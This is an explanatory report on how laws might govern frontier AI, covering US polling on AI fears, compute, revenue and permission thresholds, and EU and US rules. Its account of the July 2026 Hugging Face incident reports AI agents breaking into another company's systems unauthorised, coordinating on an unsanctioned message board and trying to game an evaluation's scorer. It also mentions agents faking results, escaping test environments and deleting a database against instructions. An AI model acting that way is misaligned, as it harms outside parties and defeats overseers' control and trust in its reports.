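# Governing fast-moving AI: what rules can target when people fear its power and autonomy

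## What people fear about advanced AI, and the events behind the fear

AI governance is the set of laws, standards, company rules and public institutions through which people try to steer how artificial intelligence is built and used. Much of its early work concerned narrow systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or recognises faces. Attention has since moved to frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the most capable level of their time. A few companies, known as frontier developers, train them. By autumn 2026, large majorities of Americans were telling pollsters that AI was moving too fast and that government should keep it under human control.

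A law can address a worry like that only through something definite, such as a training run, a product release, a company's records, or a duty to pay for damage. Whether the rule resolves the worry depends on which worry it was, and public debate tends to mix several together.

A model is the trained program at the centre of an AI system. Developers run enormous amounts of text, images and code through it and adjust its internal numbers until the output is useful. An AI agent is a system that uses a model to carry out a task over many steps, using software, accounts or other systems. For example, it can run a program, read the result and go on to the next command. Thousands of agents can use the same model at once, each working on its own task.

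Capability is what a system can do. Autonomy is how much it does without a human deciding or approving each step. A system can have much of one and little of the other. A chess program can beat any human player but does nothing until somebody starts a game, while a script that deletes old files every night has full autonomy and hardly any capability. People are now mostly alarmed by systems with a good deal of both. Internal deployment is a company's use of a model it built, often before any public release. Outsiders see little of this use, and the most serious incident of 2026 began during internal deployment.

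### Four different fears

Misuse is the most familiar fear. A person uses AI to do harm they already intended, such as fraud, hacking or building a weapon, and the system does what its user asks. Someone is to blame, and the practical question is who can access which capabilities.

Loss of control is any situation in which humans can no longer direct, restrain or stop an AI system, whether temporarily or permanently. It does not require malicious intent, since a system may pursue an ordinary task in a way that nobody approved.

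Other people worry that AI will concentrate economic, political or military power in a few hands. The danger in this case is what the owners do with the technology, which may work exactly as they intend. Keeping the strongest models from the public makes misuse harder, but it also adds to this concentration by leaving those models with a handful of companies and the governments that deal with them.

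The fear about speed differs from the others because speed does harm only indirectly, by making the other dangers harder to handle. Statutes, court cases and safety research all take longer than the gap between one model and the next. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, leaders of frontier developers have themselves called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up, while President Trump has resisted one for fear of giving China an advantage.

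People also worry about AI's effects on jobs, schools, electricity bills and the environment. These concerns fall outside the four, but they affect how people answer general questions about AI. One respondent in the same article, a Minnesota truck driver, said his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, then brought up the film *Terminator*. If a pollster asked him whether AI is moving too fast, his answer would combine both concerns.

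### What the polls measured

In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 percent of American adults were concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival", including 38 percent who were very concerned and 35 percent who were somewhat concerned. Another 25 percent were not so concerned or not concerned at all. Quinnipiac polled 1,202 people and published the results on 30 September 2026, according to the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet's report *Ankete göre ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığı tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor*.

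When respondents to the same poll were asked which concerned them more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. People who feared both had to choose one, so the 33 percent figure does not show how many fear loss of control. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, reported that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. The Quinnipiac wording also combines misuse with concentration of power, because the "humans" who use AI to do harm could be criminals or a government.

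Evidence on the fear of concentrated power is less direct. Quinnipiac found that 74 percent of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, while 3 percent had a lot. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports the spring results of Chapman University's survey ranking American fears. Corrupt government officials came first, as they do year after year, followed by another world war and AI harming the political process. AI hurting the economy came seventh. People with these fears may not feel much safer if control of AI passes from companies to the state.

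In a survey of 2,140 US adults by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64 percent said AI is developing "too fast", 27 percent "about right" and 8 percent "too slow". The Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber reported the survey, conducted from 24 to 28 September, in *ABD'lilerin yüzde 64'ü yapay zekanın çok hızlı geliştiğini düşünüyor*. Democrats were more likely to say "too fast" (76 percent) than Republicans (54 percent). About 8 in 10 of all respondents thought it extremely or very important for the US government to ensure that AI stays under human control, and about as many wanted the government to protect the workforce. Forty-five percent considered competing with China that important.

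The general mood had soured well before July, so the dates do not support crediting these numbers to the events of the summer. In the Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), with fieldwork from 17 to 23 February, 63 percent gave that answer and 16 percent chose "not sure". YouGov (2026) got 71 percent in May. Quinnipiac allows a cleaner comparison because it asked the same question before and after the summer, about whether AI will do more harm than good in daily life. In mid-March, 55 percent expected more harm, up 11 points from April 2025, as Birnbaum (2026) reported in *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them*. In September it was 53 percent. Fear of loss of control may have grown over the summer, but questions about pace and daily life would not pick that up.

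Poll results depend heavily on how the question is worded. In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, described in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 33 percent of people saw a "high risk" of human extinction from the growth of AI. That is less than half of Quinnipiac's 73 percent on survival, but the two figures are compatible because a person can be somewhat concerned about something that could happen without thinking it likely. Far more people in the ABC poll saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems (73 percent) or of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI (62 percent). A politician could make the same public look panicked by quoting only the 73 percent on survival, or calm by quoting only the 33 percent on extinction.

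Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* found overall confidence in AI to act in the public interest almost unchanged at 46 percent between late 2024 and August 2026. The stable total hid opposite shifts by party, as confidence fell from 56 to 44 percent among Democrats and rose from 45 to 56 percent among Republicans. It also found that people's actual knowledge of AI does not match their own estimate of it, which is a reason to treat their answers to technical questions with caution.

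These polls measure belief, so they can't tell a legislator whether the dangers are real or what to do about them. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, but a respondent can favour "standards" without having a view on what they should contain or who should enforce them. Opinion is divided on who should oversee AI, and no option has majority support. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a December 2025 survey of 1,001 registered voters in which 28 percent chose the industry itself, 26 percent the state governments, 24 percent Congress and 11 percent the president. The AP-NORC poll found that 39 percent trusted neither party on AI. All these surveys cover only the United States, and opinion in other countries may well differ.

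### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody had told the agents to do this. Most of what the public knows comes from two accounts dated 26 August. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises the company's own investigation, which a longer technical report published beside it covers in more detail. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) was written by two staff members of METR, a research organisation that studies AI agents, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety.

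OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation in which each agent had to exploit a weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of data as proof. OpenAI had turned off certain safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. The experiments launched tens of thousands of agents on several models. Agents running on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the attack, and agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

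The agents were supposed to work in isolation. METR found that roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that one agent had set up without authorisation, and that about 700 later joined the attack. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained credentials and limited internal data. According to OpenAI's technical report, they also downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data.

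Both investigations trace the attack to the test. OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Some were impossible by accident. Agents stuck on them began looking for ways to cheat, though the two accounts differ in emphasis. OpenAI lists attempts to look up solutions online as a primary cause of the attack. METR concludes that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal answer keys. Many agents had already obtained the hidden data through a shortcut, but in their written reasoning they assumed that the scorer would also check how they got it. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the intrusion did not improve their scores.

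In one log of this written reasoning, published by OpenAI, an agent describes the attack on Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized". METR also documents agents that joined the attack after recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks. Instructions against such behaviour, or at least some understanding of the limits, were evidently not enough to prevent it.

OpenAI was slow to recognise the warning signs. In late May, an internal team saw agents using an earlier message board. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, responders traced the activity to an evaluation, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. In early July agent activity knocked an internal service offline. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July, while the leaders responsible for the response were still unaware of what the message board meant. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion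 on 16 July. OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July, the day agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. It connected the two cases on 20 July and went public on 21 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

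The incident is strong evidence that AI agents can cause serious harm without human direction, since hundreds of them did serious damage to an outside company over several days and no human directed it. It is weaker evidence for the more dramatic fears about loss of control. The agents were trying to get a passing grade in a test that asked them to hack, production safeguards were absent, and OpenAI began to contain the agents once its staff understood what was happening. The incident is also relevant to fears about speed, because eight days passed between the start of the main attack and the alarm that led OpenAI to it. It is relevant to misuse too, because OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon, and a person could then deliberately set such a group of agents on a target. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". One of the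 outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, also called it that and said it might be the last one we get.

The evidence has limits. METR's team spent six days on OpenAI's premises and took no payment, though it accepted free computing credits worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI could redact non-public information. Because the transcripts were so long, METR had to use AI agents for much of the reading, and it calls those agents often unreliable. It stands by its conclusions but admits that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of its drafting decisions. METR's review did not cover how OpenAI handled the matter, so the account of how OpenAI missed the warnings comes from OpenAI itself.

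The Hugging Face incident was the worst such case on record at the time, but not the only one. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had documented 44 incidents involving major developers' agents. Some agents went against what their users wanted, while others escaped from a test environment or faked their results. The count combines very different things, such as faked results and break-ins, and nobody can calculate a rate from it without knowing how many agents ran without trouble.

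## What a rule can attach to: computing power, models, companies, uses and permissions

A legislator who shares the public's fear of AI still has to choose a target, the specific thing a rule acts on. In road safety, legislators want fewer deaths, and one target they use is speed. Speed is a good target because drivers and courts agree on what 50 kilometres an hour means, police can measure it from the roadside, drivers can slow down, and slower crashes kill fewer people. Recklessness may be closer to the real cause of many deaths, but police have no device that measures it.

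The same four tests apply to AI:

1. People can define the target well enough to agree on whether a given case falls inside it.
2. Somebody outside the company can observe it.
3. The company or person under the rule can change it.
4. Changing it makes the feared harm less likely or less severe.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written by experts who advised the state's governor, uses similar considerations. It starts with whether a threshold fits the rule's purpose, then considers when the measured quantity becomes known, how hard it is to measure and whether outsiders can verify it. Timing matters because a developer can hardly have followed rules about training data if it learns only after release that they covered its model. When companies decide for themselves whether a rule applies to them, many may do nothing. The report cites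 an earlier AI policy in New York as an example.

A rule needs a stated target. In August the advocacy group ARI (2026) claimed that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models on "unspecified criteria". If that is right, developers cannot tell what they would have to change, and outsiders cannot tell whether blocking the releases makes anyone safer.

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares specific rules, such as a fixed protocol for testing dangerous capabilities, with broad principles, such as that AI systems should be safe and secure. Specific rules are easier to enforce and give developers more certainty, but they go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. Schuett and colleagues recommend starting with broad principles under close supervision and making them more specific over time. Because this requires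 capable supervisors, and they assume that regulators now have limited expertise, they also want governments to build that expertise urgently.

Most AI laws have a trigger, which determines who the law covers, and a duty, which is what they must do. The EU and several American states use training computation only as a trigger and do not require anyone to use less of it. A trigger mainly has to pass the first two tests and pick out roughly the right developers, while the duty has to pass all four tests.

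### What counts as loss of control

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, compare three prominent texts that define loss of control differently. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, a review by a large international group of experts, covers scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models sets a much lower bar and defines it as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

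The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, has the broadest wording. Its definition lists seven kinds of behaviour, and a system meets it by showing any one of them. These include acting contrary to its instructions, operating beyond its intended scope and subverting a shutdown mechanism. Only the last of the seven mentions harm to humanity.

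In a case that Stix and colleagues cite, a coding agent deleted a company's database after its user told it to change nothing. The deletion plainly meets the bill's definition of loss of control. It arguably meets the Code's as well, because the user could not reliably direct the agent. It falls outside the Safety Report's definition because regaining control was easy. The same is probably true of the Hugging Face break-in. A duty to report every loss of control could therefore produce a very large number of reports under the bill's definition and perhaps none under the Safety Report's.

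Stix and colleagues propose sorting events into three degrees by severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which includes stopping the AI system from doing more. A deviation causes limited harm and is fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control does great damage and is hard but possible to contain. Strict loss of control is permanent and affects all of humanity, as extinction would.

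Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works to see where discussion of loss of control falls on these axes, and found 40 scenarios. Only 12 were concrete enough to estimate the economic damage. Eight of those described bounded loss of control, and four, all about human extinction, described strict loss of control. They set the line between a deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion in damage. They got this figure by adjusting for inflation a $1 billion threshold from a 2011 risk assessment, which the US Department of Homeland Security and other agencies used to decide when a cyberattack on data counted as a national-level event.

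The three categories are useful, but the numbers behind them are rough, as Stix and colleagues acknowledge. They used the same damage estimate for both axes, so their graph cannot show an event that is severe but easy to stop. The least costly of the 12 scenarios costs about $30 billion, which gives little reason to draw the lower line at $1.4 billion rather than, say, $10 billion. They also infer from the absence of small scenarios that the term should not cover small events, but people who write about future AI disasters were unlikely to include something as minor as a deleted database.

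A bigger difficulty for legislators is that nobody knows how severe or persistent an event is until it is under way. A rule based on severity or persistence can trigger an emergency response or a later report, but a developer cannot use it to decide what to do on an ordinary day. To prevent harm, a rule has to target something that exists before anything goes wrong.

### Training computation

The most common choice so far is the amount of computation used to train a model. Regulators count the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps such as multiplications, over the whole training process. Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, required reports on models above 10^26 FLOP, ten times that threshold. California's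 SB 53 also uses 10^26. According to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, New York, Illinois and a bipartisan draft in the House of Representatives have followed California's language.

Computing power is relatively easy to observe early. Developers estimate it before training because they have to budget for it, and the companies that run data centres may be able to check it from outside. Caputo (2025) adds that regulators can roughly predict what a large training run would produce by using "scaling laws", the statistical relationships between computing power and performance. The burden of rules based on computing power also fell on a few big companies that could bear it.

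The 10^26 FLOP threshold in Biden's order was a rough stand-in for "the next generation of models", and no research shows that danger begins there. No model on the market had crossed it when the order adopted it, and Grok 3 became the first in February 2025. The threshold was meant for a handful of systems, but Maldonado cites projections by the research group Epoch AI that roughly 30 notable models will exceed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

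A computing-power threshold also misses some models that matter. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) judge in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that it almost certainly fell below 10^26 FLOP. Developers can also make a small, capable model by distillation, training it on the output of a larger one. Some harmful systems need hardly any computation. Tech Policy Press' *Bigger Might Not Be Better* gives the example of simple algorithms in schools and government.

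How to count the computation used to train a model is also open to dispute. Developers often use one model to generate training data for another, and lawmakers have to decide whether the computation behind that data counts. They also have to decide how to count training runs that fail and restart from an earlier point, and future models that may go on learning after release, so that training never ends. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that some proposed counting rules, such as leaving out discarded branches of a project, would let developers hide large parts of their work. If two states settle these questions differently, the same model could be subject to the law in one and exempt in the other.

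Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of this and propose a more limited role for them. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) treats them as a filter that leads to further scrutiny. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* describes a two-stage system in which models above a slowly rising threshold are tested for dangerous capabilities, and only the results can lead to restrictions. Bommasani and colleagues also think compute works best as an initial filter.

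When a threshold is used that way, covering too few models is a more serious problem than covering too many. Extra coverage leads to little more than some unnecessary testing, but nobody will test a model that the threshold misses. Raising the threshold over time spares small companies but makes that problem worse. The EU partly addresses it by letting regulators also consider a model's benchmark results, its number of business users and other criteria, and by letting a scientific panel alert them to a risky model below the threshold. The European Commission can also amend the threshold, while Maldonado notes that California's law requires only an annual reassessment.

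### Why cheaper training weakens thresholds

The computation needed to reach a given level of ability keeps falling. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) base a model of AI progress on two past trends. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.4 times as many operations because hardware improves, and better algorithms make each operation about 2.8 times as effective. Together, these trends mean a fixed budget buys about 3.9 times as much effective computation every year.

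On the algorithmic trend alone, developers could match a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today with about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP next year. After a little over two years they would need less than 10^25, so an equally capable model would fall below the European threshold as well as the American one.

A threshold based on training cost becomes outdated even faster. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and more than $100 million worth of computation to train. Legislators added the cost condition because falling prices would otherwise have brought more and more ordinary models under the bill. The condition would have limited this, but it would also have exempted later models as capable as those the bill covered. Better hardware and better algorithms both reduce the cost of a given ability, so at the rates above a developer could match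 a $100 million model for about $6.5 million two years later. New York's law began with a similar $100 million floor, which legislators removed in March 2026.

Leading companies meanwhile increase their spending, by a factor of about 3.6 a year in the model of Gundlach and colleagues. Their lead in computation therefore grows without limit. Their lead in performance may not. The model relies on a scaling law for "loss", a measure of how badly a system predicts text, so that lower is better:

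L(C) = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

C is effective computation in FLOP. As it grows, the first term shrinks towards zero and the loss approaches a floor of 1.7. If two developers both start with $1,000 and only one raises its spending every year, that developer pulls ahead at first. With these figures, the gap peaks after a little over three years and then narrows, because both are approaching the same floor and the bigger spender is closer to it. Under an older scaling law, the gap peaks after about ten years.

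If this is right, any threshold high enough to exempt small developers will eventually exempt models that are nearly as good as the leaders'. But this is far from certain. Gundlach and colleagues' model describes training on a fixed body of human text, and they are unsure whether it holds when AI systems learn from their own output or from data chosen during training. Their evidence is also mixed. The gap with the best models had narrowed remarkably among models sold at similar low prices, but sparse data on models of the same size suggested that it was constant or even growing.

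### Computation after training

Models can now gain ability from the computation they use while running, known as inference, as well as from training. OpenAI's o1 and later models from other companies work through a problem before answering, and they tend to do better the longer they work. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that neither the EU threshold nor the revoked American order takes account of inference. In its example, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 FLOP of training in a model that reasons at length or produces many answers. Those figures are illustrative, not measured, but a gap of that size would put the second model well under every threshold now in use.

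A training threshold also doesn't measure how many copies of a model are running. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether hundreds of small models working in parallel are less dangerous than one large model just because each took less computation to train. It is hard to believe they are after the Hugging Face incident, in which hundreds of agents worked together.

Regulators could try to apply rules to inference. Ansari examined twenty ways to monitor it, verify it or enforce limits on it, and found that the underlying technology for fifteen of them was already in commercial use. None was adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself. Many depend on a commercial provider, so they are less effective when people run a model on their own hardware. Monitoring individual queries intrudes on users' privacy far more than checking a training run does.

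### Regulating the company

In a July 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that the law should mainly target frontier AI companies because model thresholds have weaknesses. Their sample trigger covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the past year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Ball wrote his part before he joined the White House's science and technology office.

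Some supporters of regulating AI companies compare frontier developers with banks. American law regulates many financial institutions as whole firms because their products change quickly and a failure inside the firm can make a safe product risky overnight. It regulates drugs one at a time because what a manufacturer does after a pill leaves the factory rarely makes that pill more dangerous. Frontier AI is closer to banking in this respect, since developers keep changing systems that millions of people already use.

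Some dangers also don't come from any single model. A foreign government could steal the algorithm behind a powerful system, or an employee could sabotage the company's safety controls. A developer might have one model that is a skilled agent but knows nothing about biological weapons, and a weaker one that has that knowledge. Together they could be dangerous even if neither is dangerous alone. A duty on the company can cover all these dangers, including those from its internal use of models. It also avoids arguments over when an altered model counts as a new one, because the company would report at regular intervals and before any decision likely to bring a large gain in capability.

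One objection is that a company could divide its spending among subsidiaries to stay under the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to look through such arrangements, and that with so few companies at the frontier, any attempt would be obvious. Dangerous capabilities could also spread to developers who spend far less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan say they do not have "any very good answer" for those developers, but they maintain that the leading companies would still need rules of their own.

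Bommasani and colleagues had advised against generic thresholds based on company size a few weeks earlier. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had shown that a small organisation can build a hugely influential model, and even OpenAI and Anthropic may look small by measures such as headcount. A size threshold could also cover a giant company from another industry that is only experimenting with AI. A trigger based on AI spending solves the last problem, so the two papers disagree less than they seem to, but it would still miss a small developer that builds an influential model while spending little.

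State laws have settled on combining computing power with revenue. California reserves its strictest rules for developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP that have at least $500 million in revenue, and Illinois uses the same definition. Revenue is easy to define, and accountants already check it. a16z's *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-Based Thresholds* argues for revenue thresholds because the alternatives go out of date quickly or are too hard to calculate. The firm invests in AI start-ups, so it has an interest in exempting them. A revenue threshold can miss a start-up that has billions of dollars from investors, trains a frontier model and uses it internally for months before selling anything.

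### Capability and use

The most direct trigger for a rule would be what a model can do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already have capability thresholds in their own safety frameworks, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes, and a model that crosses one requires stronger security and tighter controls on deployment. Such thresholds closely match fears of misuse, because testers can try to find out whether a model could, for example, help someone build a biological weapon.

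But full testing has to wait until there is a model to test, whereas a developer can estimate computation in advance. Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that if finding a dangerous property brings regulation, developers have a reason not to look for one. This matters because the public depends on developers for much of what it knows about these systems. Capability is an even worse target for rules meant to prevent loss of control, because Stix and colleagues found no consensus on which abilities an AI system would need to cause it, or at what level those abilities become dangerous.

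A rule can also use either a fixed standard or a moving one. Maldonado wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation write a capability-based definition and update it as the technology advances. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI in relative terms, as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. A relative definition keeps the category small, and it makes sense if the worry is about unknown dangers that will appear first in the most advanced systems. It makes much less sense for misuse, because a model that can help someone make a pathogen does not become safer when a better model comes out.

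A rule can instead attach to what people do with AI. This suits harms such as discrimination in hiring, where the size of the training run is irrelevant and the same program may be harmless in one setting and damaging in another. But it is hard to define what counts as a use. HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025, would have required impact assessments for AI systems whose decisions could materially affect a person's access to jobs, loans or other services. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that an employer who advertised a job on social media might have had to write an assessment, because the platform's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

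Rules on how a system is used are poorly suited to preventing loss of control. Training may give a system a tendency to deceive people before it has any users, and its later users can't be relied on to detect the problem because they may be the people it deceives.

### An agent's permissions

Stix and colleagues want policymakers to start with the conditions around an AI system, since nobody agrees on which capabilities lead to loss of control. They consider its deployment context (the task and setting), its affordances (the resources and connections through which it can affect the world) and its permissions (its authorisations to use them). For example, an agent's connection to a company's email server is an affordance, and a setting that lets it read messages but not send any is a permission. They advise granting only what the task requires, which computer security specialists call the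 principle of least privilege.

A rule on permissions applies equally to cheap and expensive models, and nobody has to determine what a model can do before applying it. It can also stop an agent's bad decision from causing damage. It offers little protection against misuse, since a criminal who runs an agent will give it every permission that helps with the crime. Outsiders also cannot see permissions unless the company keeps records and shares them. A limit that exists only as an instruction may not hold. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were not authorised to do so, but they had found a way to reach its systems. Stix and colleagues add that future systems might manipulate people into granting them more access.

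### One fear and six targets

One fear is that an AI agent working inside the company that built it will break into another company's systems without being told to. The table covers only this fear and applies the four tests to six possible targets for a rule.

| Target | Can people define it? | Can an outsider observe it? | Can the company change it? | Would changing it reduce this harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
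| Training computation | Yes, once the law says what to count | Partly, through data-centre operators | Yes, before training | Only weakly, since small models can work in groups |
| Training cost | Yes, but accounting methods differ | Partly, through company accounts | Yes, before training | Only weakly, and less each year as training gets cheaper |
| Company revenue | Yes | Yes, through audited accounts | Only by selling less | No |
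| Measured capability | Partly; tests of hacking skill exist, but the dangerous level is disputed | Yes, with access to the model | Partly, at some cost to useful skills | Yes, if the tests measure the right skill |
| Use | Partly; "internal testing" covers many activities | Only with access to company records | Yes | Partly, since an agent can go astray during an approved use |
| Permissions | Yes, for each system | Only with access to logs or an inspection | Yes, at any time | Yes, if software enforces them |

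Revenue passes the first two tests but fails the last, so a law can use it to decide which companies to cover but not to define what they must do. Restricting agents' permissions offers the best chance of preventing the break-in, but a regulator could not see those permissions from outside. A law could use revenue or AI spending to select companies, require them to restrict what their agents can reach, and provide for inspections to check. Ball and Ramakrishnan also allow for mixtures, and think a model-based trigger with company-wide duties could be a sensible intermediate step. A small developer with a capable agent would still fall outside any such law if the developer stayed below the trigger.

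The answers would be different for someone who worries that a few companies are gaining too much power. To them, a company's size is part of the danger, and tighter permissions for its agents would not reduce its power.

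## Rules on training and releasing powerful models

Once legislators have settled which developers a law covers, they have to decide when officials may intervene. Before training starts, officials can judge only a budget and a rough forecast of what the model will do, but a refusal then costs the developer little. Shortly before release, testers can examine the finished model, but by then the company has spent its money and wants to sell, and somebody could steal the model.

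### From training run to withdrawal

The lightest rule requires developers to tell an authority when they plan a large training run, which gives officials time to prepare without delaying the work. A stricter rule requires tests before release. Evaluators try to get the model to do something dangerous, such as breaking into a practice network, and watch how it behaves when it has a chance to evade supervision. They learn more from a success than from a failure, because a model that fails today may succeed once somebody finds a better way to instruct it.

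A worrying result can lead to conditions on release, such as filters that block certain requests. It can also lead to staged access, in which the developer gives the model to a small vetted group and widens access if nothing goes wrong. If no condition is enough, an authority with the legal power can refuse the release.

Withdrawal after release works only while the developer runs the model on computers it controls. Once a company has published a model's weights, the internal numbers that training produces, anybody can keep a copy. Even a model on the company's own servers can be hard to stop quickly if nobody has planned for it. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two members of the House of Representatives introduced in July 2026, would require developers to maintain ways of suspending or shutting down their advanced systems, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what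 regulations are lawmakers pushing?*

### What the European code requires

The EU has rules for most of these steps. Its AI Act places extra duties on companies that offer models posing systemic risk, and the compute threshold largely determines which models those are. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) explains how a company can meet those duties. Signing the Code is voluntary, and a company may show that it complies another way (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused.

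A developer's first duty under the Act is to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which can happen before training ends. A signatory must also have a Safety and Security Framework, which sets out how the company will keep systemic risks acceptable. Signatories commit to creating, implementing and updating it, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. The framework must be ready within four weeks of the notice and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market.

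During development, the company runs lighter tests at trigger points it has chosen in advance, such as a certain amount of training computation or a decision to give more people access. Before release, it makes a full assessment, which must cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of control. Independent evaluators must take part unless the model is as safe as one that has already been through the process, or the company has looked for qualified evaluators and found none.

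For loss of control, the Code directs companies to consider a model's abilities, its tendencies and the tools it can reach. Relevant abilities include evading human oversight, self-replication and automating AI research. Relevant tendencies include deception and resistance to having its goals changed. Companies' security measures must also account for the possibility that a model will try to copy itself out of their systems.

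The company then compares the results with its own criteria for acceptable risk. If the risk is too high, the company must reduce it before proceeding, which may mean adding safeguards, restricting access, withholding the model or withdrawing it. The Code suggests staged access for vetted users as one safeguard. By the time of release, the company must give the Commission's AI Office a report explaining why it considers the model safe enough, but it does not have to wait for approval.

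CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considered the safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. The chapter's weakness is that each company writes its own criteria. Since researchers don't agree on which abilities lead to loss of control, two companies could get identical test results, reach opposite decisions and both comply. The Commission, which has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026, could challenge a decision that looked careless, but it would have no fixed level of risk to judge it against.

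### The American voluntary scheme

The United States has no comparable federal law. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary process for developers to share frontier models with the government before public release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), links the order to the cybersecurity risks of frontier models. The process is meant to give officials time to raise problems before release, but companies can decline to take part, and a voluntary process alone gives officials no power to stop a release.

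That same month, the government used a different power, export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. Because of them, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had to cut off access to two of its most advanced models on 12 June. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June and access returned the next day, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* Officials could therefore force a withdrawal, but through a law written for another purpose, whereas a statute on releases would limit officials as well as companies.

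In September, six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. It too is voluntary, and each company still decides whether to release its models.

### Proposals for a power to block models

In September, Senate majority leader John Thune, a Republican, was negotiating a draft that would go much further with Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported the terms on 11 September, based on conversations with Senate aides and others close to the talks. The negotiators had not published a text, so the terms could change.

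The draft Senate bill would create a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that developers of the most advanced models would have to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and developers could challenge the decision in federal court. Reuters reported in *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) that the senators also discussed letting the commerce secretary request proof that a developer is taking reasonable steps. The draft would also override state AI laws.

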